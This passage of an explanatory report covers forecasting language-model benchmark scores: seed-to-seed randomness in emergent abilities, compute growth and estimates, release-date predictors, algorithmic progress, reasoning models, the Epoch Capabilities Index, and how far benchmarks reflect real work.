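A forecast can also fail because two training runs with the same recipe turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters, among other things. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed one cluster of successes and another of failures. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

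Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. They took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset part of it at random 80 times, and continued training on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0% because the model never learned to answer in the right format, and others reached 25% or more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run scored about as well as guessing or better. The split therefore mainly reflects whether the model learned the answer format, rather than its knowledge of the subjects.

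*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed such jumps during the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. On a task that involved continuing a repeated sequence, all ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, although the timing varied from seed to seed.

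In each case, the probability of the correct token rose abruptly when the model learned certain attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability. This is good evidence that the jump reflected a real change inside the model, at least on these simple tasks.

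Pooled results can hide sudden jumps in ability. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition in the scores of thousands of models on any of twelve benchmarks. But if different models gain an ability at different sizes, the curve through all of their scores will be smooth even if each model gains it suddenly.

Nobody knows how much luck of this kind affects the largest models, because training many copies of one would be too expensive. Where it matters, a forecaster can at best estimate the chance of success. Suppose a model has an even chance of learning a task during training, and will score 90% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The average score is 50%, but a forecast of 50% would be wrong by 40 points either way.

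## How far compute serves as a basis for forecasts

Owen's method estimates a model's score from the compute used to train it. People who plan for AI often want to know when models will have a particular ability, such as repairing faulty software on their own. Using the method to predict that date requires assuming that training compute will grow as projected, that the relationship between compute and score will hold for larger models, that better training methods won't change this relationship in the meantime, and that a high score means a model has the ability.

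### The growth of compute

Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about two and a half years, so Owen's errors of 6 and 18 points for a tenfold increase would apply to forecasts about that far ahead.

The supply of chips has recently grown at a similar rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is only indirect evidence about training runs, because companies also use new chips for experiments and serving customers.

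A moderate error in predicting compute growth changes a forecast score only slightly, because the curve uses the logarithm of compute. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rises by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so if a forecaster expects a tenfold increase and compute grows only fivefold, the forecast will be less than 4 points too high. The predicted date for reaching a given score can be much further off. If compute doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, a tenfold increase would take five years instead of two and a half.

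A forecaster also needs to know how much compute existing models used, and developers of the leading models often don't disclose it. Epoch AI estimates compute from public information. For Mistral Large, it used the reported cost of training and an assumed hourly price for the chips. Its 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of five, and its estimate for the Chinese model GLM-4 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It had no estimate for OpenAI's o1, so its trend of accuracy against compute leaves out o1 and many of the other top-scoring models.

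### Compute or release date

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether release dates, which are public, predict scores as well as compute does. They took 38 models with results on six benchmarks and sorted them by date into four groups. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, which were those that scored at least as high as every model with less compute, when predicting from compute, or every earlier model, when predicting from dates.

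Some of the methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or date with a sigmoid. Others first predicted a measure of general ability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score. That measure was either a general capability score, which is the first principal component of results on several benchmarks, or a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. An error of 0.119 is about 12 percentage points.

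| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through a general capability score | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Through Chatbot Arena ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |

Compute and date did about equally well in direct forecasts, but date did better in both two-step methods. This is probably because developers of frontier models use better designs, data and training methods each year as well as more compute, and date reflects all of these changes. Scaled compute corrects for an unbalanced choice of model size and data, but it does not account for the other improvements.

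Release date's advantage over compute probably applies only to frontier models. In a separate test on all the models, Pimpale and colleagues used a sigmoid to predict benchmark scores from each measure, and the error was 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for date. Developers release small models alongside large ones, so a release date can't distinguish between them. A date also can't be used to predict what would happen if a company spent ten times more than usual on its next model.

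The frontier results are also noisy, because there were few frontier models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months. The gap between 0.119 and 0.125 means very little, and even the gap between 0.105 and 0.082 could be partly due to chance.

### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues lacked compute figures for most frontier models, so they predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real problems in software projects. They forecast that by January 2026 a model in a simple agent program would solve 54% of the problems and the best agents would solve 87%.

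*The November Revolution*, a chapter of an online book, allows a partial check of the forecasts. It gives OpenAI's score for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 74.9%. That was 21 points above the simple-agent forecast, but GPT-5 is a reasoning model and the forecast assumed no extra computation at the time of answering. The score was also 12 points below the 87% forecast for the best agents, with five months left. Reaching 87% would have required a gain of more than 2 points a month, so GPT-5's score alone doesn't show whether that forecast was right.

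The two forecasts are so far apart because the program around a model can matter as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple program and 62% in the best public program known to use it. Its training compute was the same in both, so no curve based on training compute could predict the difference.

### Better models from the same compute

Training methods can shift scores just as much. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3-70B (April 2024) and Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) each took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Llama scored 22% and Qwen scored 58%. Scores on this benchmark rise by about 17 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so a 36-point gain would normally take more than a hundred times as much compute. The trend on MATH Level 5 is noisy and this pair is extreme, but Epoch AI found on both MATH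 Level 5 and GPQA Diamond that newer models tend to beat older ones trained with equal compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly such improvements accumulate. They first gave each model a single capability value C, calculated from its benchmark results, and then related it to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The researchers estimated k within each of three generations of Llama models, where the method stayed the same while compute varied, and got an average of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate k.

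A sixfold saving in compute equals about 0.8 orders of magnitude. On GPQA Diamond, that would make a forecast about 9 points too low after one year if the curve did not reflect better methods. The shortfall would probably be smaller for a curve like Owen's, because larger models tend to be newer and the slope of the curve therefore already includes some of the progress in methods. The forecast can therefore be accurate as long as compute and methods advance together as they did before. If the growth of compute slowed and methods kept improving, the curve would predict too little progress.

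### The best scores at each level of compute

Forecasters can account for differences in training by predicting the best score that developers can get from a given amount of compute, instead of the typical score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with thousands of models that had gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or solve problems. They fitted a sigmoid that was meant to lie above the scores of 98% of the models at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it gave 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

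The researchers fitted this upper edge to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so no more than about 4% of the newer models scored above the line, when 2% should have. Even a flat line that ignored compute did fairly well by this measure. Across all six benchmarks, the share of models below it missed 98% by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

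The result also provides little evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolation by testing each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. Each period lasted about three months. They later checked about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026, and the old curve still lay above nearly all of the best scores on every benchmark except MATH Level 5.

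On MATH Level 5, the best attainable score at a given amount of compute kept rising. In a separate fit, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains may be due to compute, since a newer model of the same size may have trained on more text. But models without post-training scored close to the best attainable on MMLU-Pro and far below it on MATH Level 5, so post-training clearly matters more for some abilities than others. A forecast from pretraining compute is therefore likely to stay accurate longer for tests of knowledge than for tests of mathematics.

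### Reasoning models

Reasoning models depart further from the conditions under which Owen fitted his curve. They learn to write out a long series of steps before answering, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The pretraining total excludes both the compute used for reinforcement learning and inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers.

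A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500 uses about 20 times as much compute on a question, although its training compute is the same. The extra steps let it break a problem into parts, check intermediate results and try another approach. On MATH Level 5, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini scored 81% in Epoch AI's tests, 23 points above Qwen2.5-72B.

In principle, a forecaster could add reinforcement learning and inference compute to the formula as separate inputs. That would require figures for both from many models, and developers disclose these even less reliably than pretraining compute. A model's score on a benchmark can also vary with the amount of inference compute, so the forecaster has to state which amount the forecast is for.

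### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI now tracks progress with an index that needs no compute figures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each model one number for its general capability, using the formula

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the formula predicts a score of 25% for a model with a capability of 140 and 72% for one with 150. For a benchmark of the same difficulty with a slope of 0.08, it predicts 39% and 59% for the same two models.

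This is the same S-shape as Owen's curve, but with capability in place of the logarithm of compute, and the fit estimates capability from the scores themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the fit makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute or release date. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method, still found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. This supports Owen's general approach, because the fit did not force that result.

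The index doesn't require every model to have been tested on the same benchmarks, so it can compare an old model with a new one even after the old benchmarks have become too easy. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough measure of how much reasoning adds. In July 2025, Alibaba released non-reasoning and reasoning versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day, and they score 139.0 and 144.8 on the index. The best non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year, so the gap equals about a year of their progress. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024.

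Ho and colleagues extended the earlier trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst case because it was right before the first reasoning models. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Reasoning may not be the only cause of the faster progress, because Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, about five months before o1-mini and o1-preview came out.

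A more recent forecast was also too low. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, based on data up to 1 September 2026, gave 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, the top of that range. The comparison is slightly imprecise because Epoch AI recalculates every model's value as new results arrive.

Epoch also changed the ECI's statistical method in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so it counts a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. In the formula, a score of 99.9% puts a model's capability about one and a half times as far above the benchmark's difficulty as a score of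 99% does.

### From a score to an ability

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score is useful only if the score reflects the ability that matters. Some evidence suggests that it often does. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 for pairs that test different kinds of task, such as mathematics and coding. But these correlations are partly due to the range of models compared. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises every correlation without showing that the tests agree about two models from the same year.

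Leading models differ in what they are good at, so the one with the higher overall score may not be the better programmer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is harder to measure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons for the gap: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. A correct forecast of a benchmark score could therefore still overstate what the model can do outside the benchmark.

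Hong and colleagues therefore tested models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use several tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test in which none of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard for an employee.
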